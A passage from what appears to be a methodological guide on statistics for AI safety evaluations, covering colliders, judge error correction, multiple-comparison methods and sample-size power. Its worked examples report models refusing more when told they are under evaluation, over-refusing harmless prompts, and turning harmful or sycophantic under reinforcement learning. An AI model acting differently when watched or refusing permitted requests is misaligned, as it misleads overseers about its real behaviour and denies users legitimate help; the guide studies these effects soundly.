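Adjusting for a consequence of the outcome also misleads. Suppose the condition correlates at 0.40 with harm, harm correlates at 0.90 with length because refusals are short, and the condition affects length only through harm. The correlation between condition and length is then 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.36. Adjusting for length reduces the correlation between condition and harm from 0.40 to 0.19, even though length has no effect on harm.

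The data cannot show which causal diagram is correct. *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* gives the example of energy intake, sodium intake and blood pressure. Reversing one arrow turns sodium intake from a confound into a mediator but doesn't change the correlations or the statistical test. Researchers have to choose the diagram using what they know about how the variables arise. If they set the condition themselves, response length cannot have caused it, so length is not a confound in that comparison.

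Length is still a concern because it may affect the judge. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that measured attack success rates in HarmBench fell as the target model produced more tokens, plausibly because the judge's error rates vary with length. The remedy is to give both conditions the same length limit and to check the judge against human raters separately on short and long answers.

### Adjusting for a common effect

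Suppose capability and safety are unrelated across models, but both attract users:

capability → downloads ← safety

Downloads are a common effect, or *collider*, of capability and safety. If downloads correlate at 0.60 with each, adjusting for them changes the correlation between capability and safety from zero to −0.36/0.64 = −0.56. A weak model with many downloads is probably downloaded because it is safe. Among models with equal downloads, the weaker ones therefore tend to be safer, and an analyst who adjusted for downloads would report a trade-off that did not exist.

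Selecting models based on a variable has the same effect as adjusting for it. Suppose 100 models are split evenly among four groups: capable and safe, capable and unsafe, weak and safe, and weak and unsafe. Capability and safety are then uncorrelated. If developers release only the models that are capable, safe or both, 75 remain. All of the weak ones are safe, compared with half of the capable ones, so the correlation between capability and safety becomes −0.50. Dropping refusals from a comparison can distort it similarly, because a refusal depends on both the model's condition and the request.

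No statistic can correct this bias afterwards, so a team should draw the causal diagram before the analysis, leave common effects out of the adjustment, and ask how each model or response entered the sample.

### When the formula itself fails

Even a perfectly measured, correctly chosen confound may not disappear. Korn (1984), in *The Ranges of Limiting Values of Some Partial Correlations under Conditional Independence*, showed that Pearson's, Spearman's and Kendall's partial correlations need not approach zero as the sample grows, even if two variables are independent given the confound. (Independent given the confound means that, among models of exactly equal capability, one score carries no information about the other.)

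Suppose two scores each have a Pearson correlation of 0.80 with capability and nothing else in common. If the data are normally distributed, the scores correlate at 0.64 with each other. For such data, *Dependence in elliptical partial correlation graphs* (2020) gives Kendall's tau as (2/π) arcsin r, which converts 0.80 to 0.59 and 0.64 to 0.44. The partial tau controlling for capability is then 0.14, when it should be zero. The partial Spearman correlation is much closer to zero, at about 0.01.

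Spearman's version can fail badly in the earlier case where the weakest models fail at harmful tasks and the strongest refuse them. Suppose seven models, from least to most capable, have safety scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 on each of two benchmarks. Capability completely determines both scores, but its rank correlation with each is zero, so the adjustment changes nothing and the partial correlation is 1.00. Spanhel and Kurz (2015) prove in *The partial copula* that a partial correlation can be arbitrarily close to 1 when the variables are independent given the confound. It can also be zero when they are dependent given the confound.

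They favour a measure that replaces each score with its percentile among cases with the same value of the confound. The Spearman correlation of these percentiles is the average of the correlations at each level of the confound. This average can be zero even when the correlation is +0.60 among weak models and −0.60 among strong ones. Estimating percentiles at every level of capability also requires far more models than most studies have.

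A more practical remedy is to fit a flexible curve instead of a straight line, then correlate the residuals and use a permutation test. *A note on the distribution of the partial correlation coefficient* (2011) reports that this worked well in simulations with as few as 20 observations, but that curves that were far too smooth or far too jagged made the false positive rate unreliable.

### Why no test works for every confound

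Shah and Peters (2018) proved in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* that this difficulty has no general solution. When the confound is continuous, such as a capability score, any test whose false positive rate stays at or below 5% however the confound acts also has at most 5% power against every real association. This is no better than ignoring the data and reporting an association at random 5% of the time.

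The intuition is that no two models have exactly the same capability, so a sufficiently jagged relation between capability and the two scores could produce any pattern in the data. Ordinary independence tests avoid this problem because they can shuffle one variable freely. The theorem also covers a comparison of two conditions that adjusts for a continuous variable.

Every useful test must therefore assume something about how the confound acts. Shah and Peters suggest making an assumption that researchers know how to judge. Their test combines the residuals from two flexible regressions and is valid if both regressions predict well enough.

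The theorem does not apply if the confound has only a few possible values, because researchers can test for an association at each value. Shah and Peters also note that a valid test exists when the distribution of one variable given the confound is known, as it is when researchers assign conditions at random.

### Small groups of related models

One model can reverse the sign of a correlation in a small group. Suppose six models, from smallest to largest, rank 2, 5, 4, 3, 1 and 6 for harm. The correlation between size and harm is +0.20, but −0.40 without the largest model.

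*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* describes such a case, in which 11 models learned to please simulated users, some of whom wanted harmful advice or political flattery. In the political task, models with safer scores on a sycophancy benchmark became less harmful (correlation −0.57, bootstrap interval −0.76 to −0.36). The paper warns that removing one model could "eliminate or even reverse" this association, and gives a leave-one-out range of −0.03 to +0.44.

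The warning is sensible, but the published range is probably wrong. Leave-one-out values normally fall on both sides of the full correlation, but this range excludes the full correlation of −0.57. The ranges for size and capability in the same task also exclude their full correlations, +0.72 and +0.76, so the low values of 0.12 and 0.10 mentioned earlier are doubtful too.

Five of the 11 models belong to the Qwen1.5 family, so leaving out a whole family would be a stricter check than leaving out one model. With so few families, no adjustment can separate size from everything else that differs between them.

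The paper's experiments are more convincing than its correlations. In a task where the model acted as a therapist, larger models became less harmful (correlation −0.84), which either size or safety training could have explained. The researchers therefore ran the same reinforcement learning on two 7-billion-parameter base models, which lacked the chat versions' safety training. Both became about as harmful as the smallest chat models, while chat models of similar size showed little or no harmful behaviour. Two models are a small sample, but the comparison holds size fixed without statistical adjustment.

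### Judges that make different errors in each condition

A judge's errors act like a confound when they depend on the condition. Chouldechova and colleagues express the expected compliance rate in terms of the true rate α:

expected rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful responses that the judge labels harmful, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless responses that it labels harmful. In their example, two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. The expected measured rates are nevertheless 46% and 60%. These figures are consistent with the following error rates:

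| | TPR | FPR | Expected measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.76 | 0.16 | 46% |
| System B | 0.90 | 0.30 | 60% |

With 200 different behaviours per system, this false difference would be significant on a chi-squared test about 80% of the time. Rank-based and exact tests don't prevent this, because they also treat the labels as correct. Pairing doesn't help either, because each system still gives a different response to the same behaviour.

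Chouldechova and colleagues report that two kinds of judge often labelled Claude 2.1's distinctive safe responses as harmful, which rarely happened with other models. They also note that some jailbreaks add strings of nonsense to a prompt, and the confused answers that result may trigger false positives.

Fine-tuning can cause the same problem. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* fine-tuned models on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions, and some of them began to answer harmful requests with a single character too. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, labelled many of these meaningless answers unsafe. For one Qwen model, measured harmfulness rose as the text became less coherent, so the classifier was counting lost capability as lost safety. Adjusting for coherence would be risky because the fine-tuning caused the incoherence, so it is safer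 to read the responses and correct the labels.

Errors that stay constant across conditions distort a comparison of average scores less. In the reinforcement-learning study, the judge's average harm score on a 1-to-5 scale was 1.7 in the therapy task and 2.5 in a general advice task, while human raters gave 2.1 and 3.3. The study mainly measures the difference between two kinds of user within a task, so a constant offset cancels out. The offset differs between the tasks, so it would not cancel in a comparison between them, where the judge found a gap of 0.8 and the human raters a gap of 1.2.

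### Correcting a compliance rate

If the judge's error rates are known, solving the equation above for α recovers the true rate:

true rate = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This gives (0.46 − 0.16)/0.60 = 50% for system A and (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60 = 50% for system B, which removes the false difference. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests.

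*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) points out that false positives matter most when harm is rare. If a model complies with 2% of requests and the judge has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, the measured rate is 6.7%, more than three times the true rate.

In practice, the error rates are estimated from responses that people have also labelled, which adds uncertainty. Suppose a judge labels 12 of 40 responses harmful. On a separate human-labelled set, it correctly identifies 18 of 20 harmful responses and 17 of 20 harmless ones. The corrected rate is (0.30 − 0.15)/0.75 = 20%. Lee and colleagues' formula gives a 95% interval from 0% to 45%, while the Wilson interval for the uncorrected 30% runs from 18% to 45%. Here, the check on harmless responses adds about 20 times as much variance as the check on harmful ones,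 so further human labels should go mainly to harmless responses.

The correction becomes unreliable with too few human labels. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) estimated one of the error rates on a film dataset from only three examples, and three of its four corrected rates were negative.

*Catching One in Five* (2026) explains that the correction also fails when the judge misses most of the harm and reports none. Suppose a judge catches a fifth of harmful responses and never gives a false positive. If a model complied with 10% of requests, the judge would still flag nothing in a test of 40 behaviours about 45% of the time.

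Comparisons need separate error rates for each condition. If a team used system A's error rates for both systems, the corrected rates would be 50% and 73%, and the false gap would grow from 14 points to 23. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that sharing error rates can even reverse the direction of a result. On biology questions, one judge's TPR minus FPR was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's, where zero would mean the judge was guessing. Correcting with shared error rates gave a confidently negative difference in accuracy when the true difference was positive. Fiedler recommends estimating the judge's quality separately for each model and reporting both values and their difference.

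A simpler solution for small studies is to have people label every response without knowing its condition, so that the ordinary tests apply. Checking 20 harmful and 20 harmless responses in each of two conditions already takes at least 80 human labels, and a paired study of 40 behaviours has only 80 responses in total.

### Removing a confound by design

The main alternatives to adjustment hold the confound fixed in the first place:

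| Design | What it holds fixed | What can still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Pairing | Everything about the behaviour | Judge errors and other differences between the set-ups |
| Changing one thing | Everything except the change | The effect may depend on the rest of the set-up |
| Matching | The variables used for matching | Every other variable |
| Stratifying | Differences between groups | Differences within groups |

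Pairing is the best starting point because it works even for differences that nobody has measured or thought of, so unreliable measurements and curved relations don't affect it.

Changing one thing at a time does the same for the set-up. The reinforcement-learning study used this to learn why larger models became safer in the therapy task but more harmful in the general advice task. It made the advice task more like therapy in three steps, first giving the chatbot the role of a therapist, then describing the user as vulnerable, then removing differences in users' writing style. The first step removed the link between size and harm, but the correlation came close to the therapy task's only after the third. The steps were cumulative, so each step's share of the effect might have been different in another order.

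Matching is useful when researchers cannot set the variable themselves. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* argues for comparing fine-tuning methods at the same capability goal. Harmfulness in its experiments generally rose during the first two passes through the data and fell later, so two methods could look different just because training stopped at different points. Because capability is a consequence of fine-tuning here, matching on it changes the question from how much harm a method causes overall to which method reduces safety less for the same gain in capability. Developers often want to know the latter.

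Stratifying suits comparisons across many finished models, whose capability nobody can assign. Taylor (1987), in *Kendall's and Spearman's Correlation Coefficients in the Presence of a Blocking Variable*, calculates Spearman's ρ within each group and weights it by the group's size minus one. The test statistic is

Σ(n − 1)ρ / √Σ(n − 1)

which roughly follows a standard normal distribution if there is no association within the groups. Suppose 18 models fall into three capability bands of six, with correlations of 0.60, 0.49 and 0.31 between two safety scores. The weighted average is 0.47 and the statistic is 7/√15 = 1.81, so p ≈ 0.07. With bands this small, shuffling scores within each band gives a more trustworthy p-value than the normal approximation.

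Using more bands removes more of the confounding but leaves fewer models in each band. If capability is normally distributed, two equal bands capture 64% of its variance, three capture 79% and five capture 90%. The rest remains as residual confounding, as it would if the capability score were unreliable. But five bands would leave only three or four models in each, too few to show whether the correlation differs between weak and strong models. Taylor tested for such differences in data on 14 groups of cancer patients and found no sign of them, which made it reasonable to report a single average.

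## What changes when many models, conditions or harm types are compared?

Suppose a team compares two equally harmful models in ten harm categories and tests each category at a threshold of 0.05. If the tests are independent and each gives a false positive 5% of the time, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Exact tests usually give fewer false positives. Fagerland and colleagues found an average rate of 2% for McNemar's exact test, which would lower the chance to 18%, still far too high.

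The number of possible tests also grows quickly, since nine models form 36 pairs. Chandrahas ranked nine models on MMLU and highlighted only the eight pairs that were adjacent in the ranking, but corrected for all 36. This was right, because the results determine which models are adjacent.

### Three corrections on one list

In this hypothetical example, a team compares two models in five harm categories and sorts the p-values. A correction replaces the usual 0.05 threshold with a stricter one for most or all of the tests.

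| Harm category | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 0.003 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Harassment | 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| Drugs | 0.021 | 0.010 | 0.0167 | 0.030 |
| Cybercrime | 0.045 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| Weapons | 0.400 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

Without correction, four categories are significant.

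The *Bonferroni correction* divides 0.05 by the number of tests and compares every p-value with the result. Only fraud passes.

*Holm's method* compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/5, the next smallest with 0.05/4, then 0.05/3, and so on, until a p-value is above its threshold. The p-values for fraud and harassment pass, but the one for drugs fails, so the team stops there.

The *Benjamini-Hochberg procedure* starts with the largest p-value. Its thresholds, from the smallest p-value up, are 0.05 × 1/5, 0.05 × 2/5 and so on, and the team looks for the largest p-value that is at or below its threshold. Weapons and cybercrime fail, but drugs passes, so drugs and every category with a smaller p-value count as significant.

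Bonferroni and Holm both control the *familywise error rate*, the probability of at least one false positive in a set of tests (the family). Holm (1979), in *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure*, showed why the later thresholds can safely be looser. Suppose three of the five categories have no real difference. The chance that any of those three has a p-value below 0.05/3 is at most 5%. Holm's method can declare one of them significant only if that happens, because when it reaches the first of them, at least three tests remain and the threshold is at most 0.05/3. The argument doesn't require independent tests, so it still holds when all the comparisons use the same behaviours.

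Holm's method rejects every null hypothesis that Bonferroni rejects and sometimes more, so there is little reason to use Bonferroni. In Holm's example with ten tests, four of them on very large effects, the chance of detecting both of two moderate effects was 0.439 with Bonferroni and 0.565 with Holm's method.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false positives among the significant results. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995) proved this for independent tests in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*. They reanalysed a trial that compared two heart attack treatments on 15 outcomes. The p-value for mortality was 0.0095, which was above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0033. But it was the fourth smallest p-value, so its Benjamini-Hochberg threshold was 0.0133, and it was significant under that procedure.

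Papers often report adjusted p-values, which are compared with 0.05, instead of adjusted thresholds. Aickin and Gensler (1996), in *Adjusting for multiple testing when reporting research results*, promoted this form of Holm's method. It multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on, which gives 0.015, 0.048, 0.063, 0.090 and 0.40 in the example. If an adjusted value would be lower than the one before it, it is raised to match it, so ties are common. Three of Chandrahas's eight neighbouring pairs had the same adjusted p-value, 0.065.

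### Tests for three or more conditions

Instead of testing every pair, researchers can first test whether the conditions differ at all. The tests for this extend those used for two conditions.

*Friedman's test* is for graded scores on the same behaviours. It ranks the conditions within each behaviour and adds up each condition's ranks. With n behaviours, k conditions and rank sums R, the statistic is

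12 / (nk(k + 1)) × Σ(R − n(k + 1)/2)²

Suppose we score six behaviours under conditions A, B and C. Scores rise from A to B to C for four behaviours, A and B are swapped for one, and B and C are swapped for another. The rank sums are 7, 12 and 17, compared with 12 each expected by chance, so the Friedman statistic is 50/6 = 8.33. The usual chi-squared approximation (with k − 1 degrees of freedom) gives p = 0.016, and counting all 46,656 ways to order the conditions across the six behaviours gives p = 0.012. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (Demšar, 2006) recommends the approximation only for more than ten rows (here, behaviours) and more than five conditions.

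The statistic cannot exceed n(k − 1), so reported values can be checked against that maximum. Downey-Webb and colleagues report 30.64 for six harm categories. If the rows were their four models, the maximum would be 4 × (6 − 1) = 20, so the test must have used other rows. These were presumably prompts or responses, which have no natural match across categories.

The *Kruskal-Wallis test* is the unpaired version for graded scores. It ranks all N scores together, and its statistic is

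12 / (N(N + 1)) × Σ(R²/n) − 3(N + 1)

where R is a condition's rank sum and n its number of behaviours. With four behaviours in each of three conditions and rank sums of 13, 24 and 41, the statistic is 7.65. The exact p-value is 0.008, but the chi-squared approximation gives 0.022, so the choice matters in samples this small.

*Cochran's Q* extends McNemar's test to yes-or-no labels under three or more conditions. If C is the number of harmful responses in a condition, B the number for a behaviour, and T the total,

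Q = (k − 1)(kΣC² − T²) / (kT − ΣB²)

Suppose 8 of 20 behaviours have different labels across three conditions. Among those eight, condition A has one harmful response, B has three and C has seven. Three of the behaviours are harmful under two conditions and the other five under one. Cochran's Q is then 2 × (177 − 121)/(33 − 17) = 7.0, with p = 0.030 from the chi-squared approximation and 0.038 from counting all 6,561 arrangements. The 12 behaviours whose labels stay the same do not affect Q. Tate and Brown found in *Note on the cochran Q test* that textbooks often missed this.

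### When a planned pairwise test is better

A significant result from any of these tests shows only that some conditions differ. Pairwise tests are needed to identify which ones, and Demšar notes that these sometimes find no significant difference between any pair.

The standard follow-up to Friedman's test compares the conditions' average ranks. It has a serious flaw, which is that the result for two conditions can depend on which others are in the comparison. Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, constructed an example in which algorithms A and B each win on 10 of 20 datasets by the same margin. A test of A and B alone gives p = 1. Adding three other algorithms made the difference between A and B significant, because the added algorithms ranked between them on some datasets and not on others. Extra algorithms can also hide a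 real difference. In a simulation where B was better than A, the sign test had a power of 0.94 and the average-rank test 0.046. Benavoli and colleagues recommend running the signed-rank or sign test on the two algorithms alone, with a correction for the number of pairs.

If the team set out to compare two particular conditions, it should test that pair directly and skip the overall test. Five conditions form ten pairs, but only four of them include the baseline, and only one compares the baseline with the condition of most interest. Testing fewer pairs makes the correction for multiple comparisons milder.

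### The cost with few behaviours

Exact p-values have a floor, so a corrected threshold may be out of reach. This table gives the number of behaviours that must change label, all in the same direction, for McNemar's exact test to pass a Bonferroni threshold:

| Number of tests | Threshold | Changes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 6 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 8 |
| 10 | 0.005 | 9 |
| 24 | 0.0021 | 10 |
| 36 | 0.0014 | 11 |

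Needing 10 changed labels instead of 6 can determine whether a result is significant when a model refuses nearly everything and only a few labels change. For unpaired graded scores with five behaviours per condition, the smallest possible Mann-Whitney p-value is 0.0079, so with seven or more tests no result can pass a Bonferroni correction at the 0.05 level.

*How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (2026), a study of disagreement between human annotators, sensibly calculates each comparison's power at the corrected threshold and draws a conclusion from the test only if the power is at least 80%. Otherwise it reports only the estimate and its interval.

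### Evaluation awareness in Indic languages

Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, studied whether models behave more cautiously when told they are being tested. They gave four open models 199 harmful and 200 harmless prompts in English and five Indic languages. Each prompt came with one of five notes, and the main comparison was between a plain note and one announcing a scored safety evaluation. They ran McNemar's test for each model in each language, which gave 24 tests for the harmful prompts and 24 for the harmless ones, and applied Holm's method to each set.

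On harmful prompts, the announcement raised refusals in all 24 cases, by 13.8 percentage points on average, and 23 of the increases were significant after correction. The effect on harmless prompts was smaller, at 3.9 points. Ten of those 24 tests had p < 0.05 before correction and three after. These are the five smallest p-values:

| Model and language | Newly refused | Newly answered | Raw p | Multiplier | Corrected p |
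|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B, Kannada | 28 | 6 | 0.0002 | 24 | 0.005 |
| Sarvam-M, Tamil | 19 | 3 | 0.0009 | 23 | 0.020 |
| Gemma-3-27B, Hindi | 11 | 0 | 0.0010 | 22 | 0.021 |
| Gemma-3-27B, Bengali | 9 | 0 | 0.0039 | 21 | 0.082 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, Kannada | 19 | 5 | 0.0066 | 20 | 0.132 |

In Bengali, nine harmless prompts changed label, all to refusal. This is the strongest result nine changes can give, but it was not significant after the correction for multiple comparisons. It would have been significant under the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, with an adjusted p-value of 0.023, as would five other results.

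The corrected p-value also depends on the other p-values in the same set of tests. On harmful prompts in Kannada, Gemma had a split of 10 to 0 and a corrected p-value of 0.006. The multiplier was only 3 because most of the other harmful-prompt tests had smaller p-values. The same split among the harmless prompts would have had a multiplier of 21 and a corrected p-value of 0.041.

Researchers therefore need a principle for deciding which tests form a family. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) groups tests "by their claims, not by convenience". In one of its families, seven of 16 results were significant before correction and six after Holm's method. The result that lost significance was a negative control, where no effect was expected.

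Garg and colleagues ran Cochran's Q across all five notes, and it was significant for seven of the 24 harmless-prompt cases instead of three. For Gemma in Bengali, the corrected p-value was 0.0002, partly because another note, a machine-style tag labelling the session as a safety test, raised refusals even more. This result does not establish that the main announcement had an effect.

Counting significant results can also hide a consistent pattern. Garg and colleagues compared a note about logging for product improvement with one about logging for review by a safety team. The second note raised refusals of harmful prompts in all 24 cases, but only four increases were significant after correction. The average increase was 4.6 points, with a 95% interval from 3.6 to 5.7. This is much better evidence of a general effect than the count of four. Demšar makes the same point with a hypothetical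 algorithm that beats another on all 1,000 datasets, which would be hard to attribute to chance even though no single difference is significant.

### Choices made after seeing the results

After seeing the scores, a team can choose judges and harm categories as well as cut-offs and tests, and the options multiply. Two judges, three cut-offs, two tests and the option of dropping one harm category make 24 possible analyses, as many as in one of Garg and colleagues' families. The analyses overlap, so the chance of at least one false positive is below the 71% for 24 independent tests, but it can be well above 5%. No correction can fix this if readers don't know which other analyses the team tried.

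Changing only the judge's prompt can change models' measured harm rates and their ranking. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, scored six models' responses to 400 HarmBench behaviours with 12 versions of a judge prompt, keeping the judge model and the definition of harm the same. DeepSeek V3's harmful response rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. GLM-5 looked more harmful than Claude Sonnet 4.6 with one version (7.9% against 5.8%) and less harmful with another (15.0% against 16.8%). Dropping a harm category could matter just as much, since the rate for copyright requests moved by up to 39.6 points across versions while the rate for harassment did not change. Zhang had no human labels, so could not determine which version was most accurate.

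Changing the judge model can change the size of an effect without changing its direction. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) tested a prompt meant to stop clinical models from giving overconfident answers. The prompt reduced unsafe answers by 24.7 points according to one judge and 13.1 according to another, on the same 1,200 pairs of responses.

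In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) listed 29 choices of this kind in a single study of how agent software affects safety scores. Replacing the judge model with a keyword search for refusals would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings.

### Writing down one primary comparison

The simplest protection is to preregister one primary comparison, which means choosing it and recording it publicly before collecting the responses. The record should name the behaviours, judge, cut-off, test and threshold. The primary comparison needs no correction because it is the only test in its family. If Garg and colleagues had named Gemma's harmless Bengali prompts as their only primary comparison, the 9-to-0 split would have counted as significant, with p = 0.004. The remaining comparisons can be corrected as a family or labelled exploratory.

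Preregistration works less well when experiments cost little to run, because a team can run the whole study privately and then register the version that worked. The template in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) therefore includes a question about how many prompts and models the team tried beforehand. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes a stricter approach, in which researchers commit to testing a model that does not exist yet. The researchers registered their data, settings and exclusion rules in March 2026, and the confirmatory result came from Grok 4.20, the first eligible model released afterwards.

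A registered plan is useful even when researchers depart from it. *IatroBench* (2026), which measures how often models withhold medical information, registered a signed-rank test for each of six models, using average scores per scenario and excluding empty responses. The main analysis instead used individual responses and gave GPT-5.2's empty ones a high harm score. The paper lists this change and reports that under the registered plan, the result would have been significant for five of the six models but not for GPT-5.2 (p = 0.08). Without the registration, readers could not have known that the GPT-5.2 result depended on the change. Gringras writes that preregistration is "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation.

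### Does correction hide real harms?

Correcting for multiple comparisons reduces false alarms but makes real effects easier to miss, which is often the worse mistake in safety work. If a model becomes more willing to help with one kind of weapon, a team that tests 24 categories and corrects for all of them may dismiss the change as non-significant, when a team that tested only that category would have caught it.

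This is a good objection to using corrected p-values to decide what to investigate. Correction makes a non-significant result even weaker evidence of safety. But it doesn't change the estimates, so researchers doing an exploratory study can publish every difference with its interval and raw p-value, and follow up anything alarming whether or not it is significant after correction.

The objection is much weaker when the team wants to announce that a particular harm has increased, because someone who searches 24 categories will often find an increase by chance. Too many false alarms would also use up the time needed to investigate real ones. Benjamini and Hochberg proposed their procedure partly for screening, where a second study will check the leads. When *LLM GerryMandering* (2026) planted known effects in test data for auditing models, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure found more of them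 than Holm's method did, but a much larger share of its findings were false.

The best follow-up is to test the suspicious category again on new behaviours, as a single planned comparison. Suppose the announcement makes Gemma refuse an extra 4.5% of harmless Bengali prompts and never has the opposite effect. With 200 new prompts, there is an 89% chance of seeing the six changes needed for significance in a single test, but only a 41% chance of seeing the ten needed in a family of 24 tests. The true effect is probably smaller than 4.5%, because chance has usually inflated a result that stands out among 24. The new prompts would give an estimate free of that bias.

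## How large a difference can a small comparison detect or rule out?

Suppose fine-tuning raises a model's true compliance rate from 20% to 40%, and a team tests one set of behaviours before fine-tuning and a different set after. How many behaviours does the team need for an 80% chance of a significant result?

With n behaviours per condition, the observed difference varies around the true value of 0.20 with a standard deviation of √((0.2 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.6)/n), or 0.632/√n. The chi-squared test sets its cut-off as if both conditions had the same rate, here 30%. That gives a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.3 × 0.7/n), or 0.648/√n, and a difference is significant when it exceeds 1.96 × 0.648/√n. To pass the cut-off 80% of the time, the true difference must be another 0.84 × 0.632/√n above it:

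0.20 = (1.96 × 0.648 + 0.84 × 0.632)/√n

Solving for n gives 81.2, so the team needs 82 behaviours per condition. Fisher's exact test is more conservative and needs about 91. With only 40 per condition, Fisher's test would detect the rise about 40% of the time. Smaller differences require far more behaviours, because the number grows with the inverse square of the difference. Detecting a rise from 20% to 30% takes 294 behaviours per condition even with the chi-squared test.

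### What 20, 50 and 100 behaviours can detect

A team with a fixed test set can run the calculation backwards to find its minimum detectable effect. These are approximate figures for a compliance rate that starts at 20%, with 80% power and a two-sided threshold of 0.05:

| Behaviours per condition | Different behaviours (Fisher's exact test) | Same behaviours, 5% become safer (McNemar's exact test) | Same behaviours, none become safer (McNemar's exact test) |
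|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 47 points | 46 points | 37 points |
| 50 | 28 points | 23 points | 15 points |
| 100 | 19 points | 14 points | 8 points |

With 20 different behaviours per condition, compliance would have to rise from 20% to 67% before the team could count on noticing.

Pairing helps less when some behaviours change in the opposite direction. If every change is a rise in harm, six are enough for significance. A single fall increases the requirement to eight rises, and two falls increase it to ten, which removes nearly all the benefit of pairing in a set of 20. The mid-p version of McNemar's test would lower the 37 points to about 31, because it needs only five changes in the same direction.

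Many published comparisons are in this range. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, report that common safety datasets contain only 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and that papers often test a subset of 40, 50 or 100. They calculate that 75 successful attacks out of 150 give a 95% interval for the success rate from 41.7% to 58.3%. In their analysis, key results from a 2024 paper by Guan and colleagues would have been inconclusive on public datasets alone. They propose that each new dataset include a small fixed subset for trying out ideas, and that researchers use the full set for their main claims.

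Collecting several responses per behaviour also helps when the test uses averages. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) repeats an example from Miller in which extra responses per question cut the minimum detectable effect from 13.2% to 7.5%. The gain has a limit, as the design effect implies.

### Simulating the test

The power of a rank test depends on the whole distribution of scores, including the share of refusals and ties, so no short formula works well and the general method is simulation. The team specifies a plausible distribution of scores for each condition, draws a random dataset of the planned size, and runs the test it intends to use, with the same treatment of zeros and correction for multiple comparisons. It repeats this thousands of times, and the share of significant results is the estimated power.

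The normal formula for an average difference can overstate the power of the signed-rank test. Suppose a model refuses 70% of behaviours both before and after fine-tuning, and its score rises by the same amount on the rest. For a random sample of 20 behaviours, the formula predicts 83% power. But the signed-rank test needs at least six non-zero differences to reach significance, and the chance of getting six or more is only 58%. Larger rises in score would not improve that chance, because they would not change the number of non-zero differences.

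*When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) found the same kind of error in tests of whether a model had seen benchmark questions in training. The textbook formula was inaccurate at the sample sizes it gave. It relies on a large-sample approximation, which is least accurate when the formula calls for a small sample.

The team can draw pairs of scores at random from a pilot study, add the smallest rise that would matter, and see how often the test detects it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* advises adding a margin to the resulting sample size because a pilot estimates the variance imprecisely.

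### Detecting a fall in a rare harm

Well-trained models often comply with only a percent or so of harmful prompts, so developers need to detect differences much smaller than those in the table above. Kaur took a model that responds harmfully to 1% of prompts and a successor that does so for 0.5%, and simulated 8,000 comparisons for each of eight test suites. The test was a one-sided z-test, which is equivalent to a chi-squared test that counts only improvements. These are the results for four of the suites:

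| Suite | Prompts | Power to detect the halving |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 14.9% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 18.7% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 22.6% |
| SafetyBench | 2,100 | 59.3% |

Reaching 80% power would take about 3,679 prompts per condition, or 4,670 with a two-sided test. None of the eight suites is that large. For a common harm, with a rate of 8%, half of the suites have enough power to detect a halving of the rate.

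The figures for rare harms are probably too optimistic. On HarmBench's 400 prompts, the older model would give four harmful responses on average and the newer one two. With counts this low, a difference of three harmful responses to none is significant under the z-test (p = 0.04) but not under Fisher's one-sided test (p = 0.12). Fisher's test would detect this halving only about 9% of the time.

Kaur's calculation also assumes that the two models face different prompts. In practice they usually face the same ones, which reduces the number of prompts needed. If the newer model fixed half of the older one's failures and added no new ones, McNemar's exact test would need about 1,600 prompts for 80% power. That is a third of the two-sided figure, but still four times the size of HarmBench.

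### What zero harmful responses can show

Putting an upper limit on one model's harm rate takes far fewer prompts than comparing two models, even if that model refuses every prompt.

If the true compliance rate is p, the chance of seeing no harmful responses to n independent behaviours is (1 − p)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%. Any higher rate would have produced at least one harmful response more than 95% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

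upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the bound is close to 3/n. Kaur traces this *rule of three* to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

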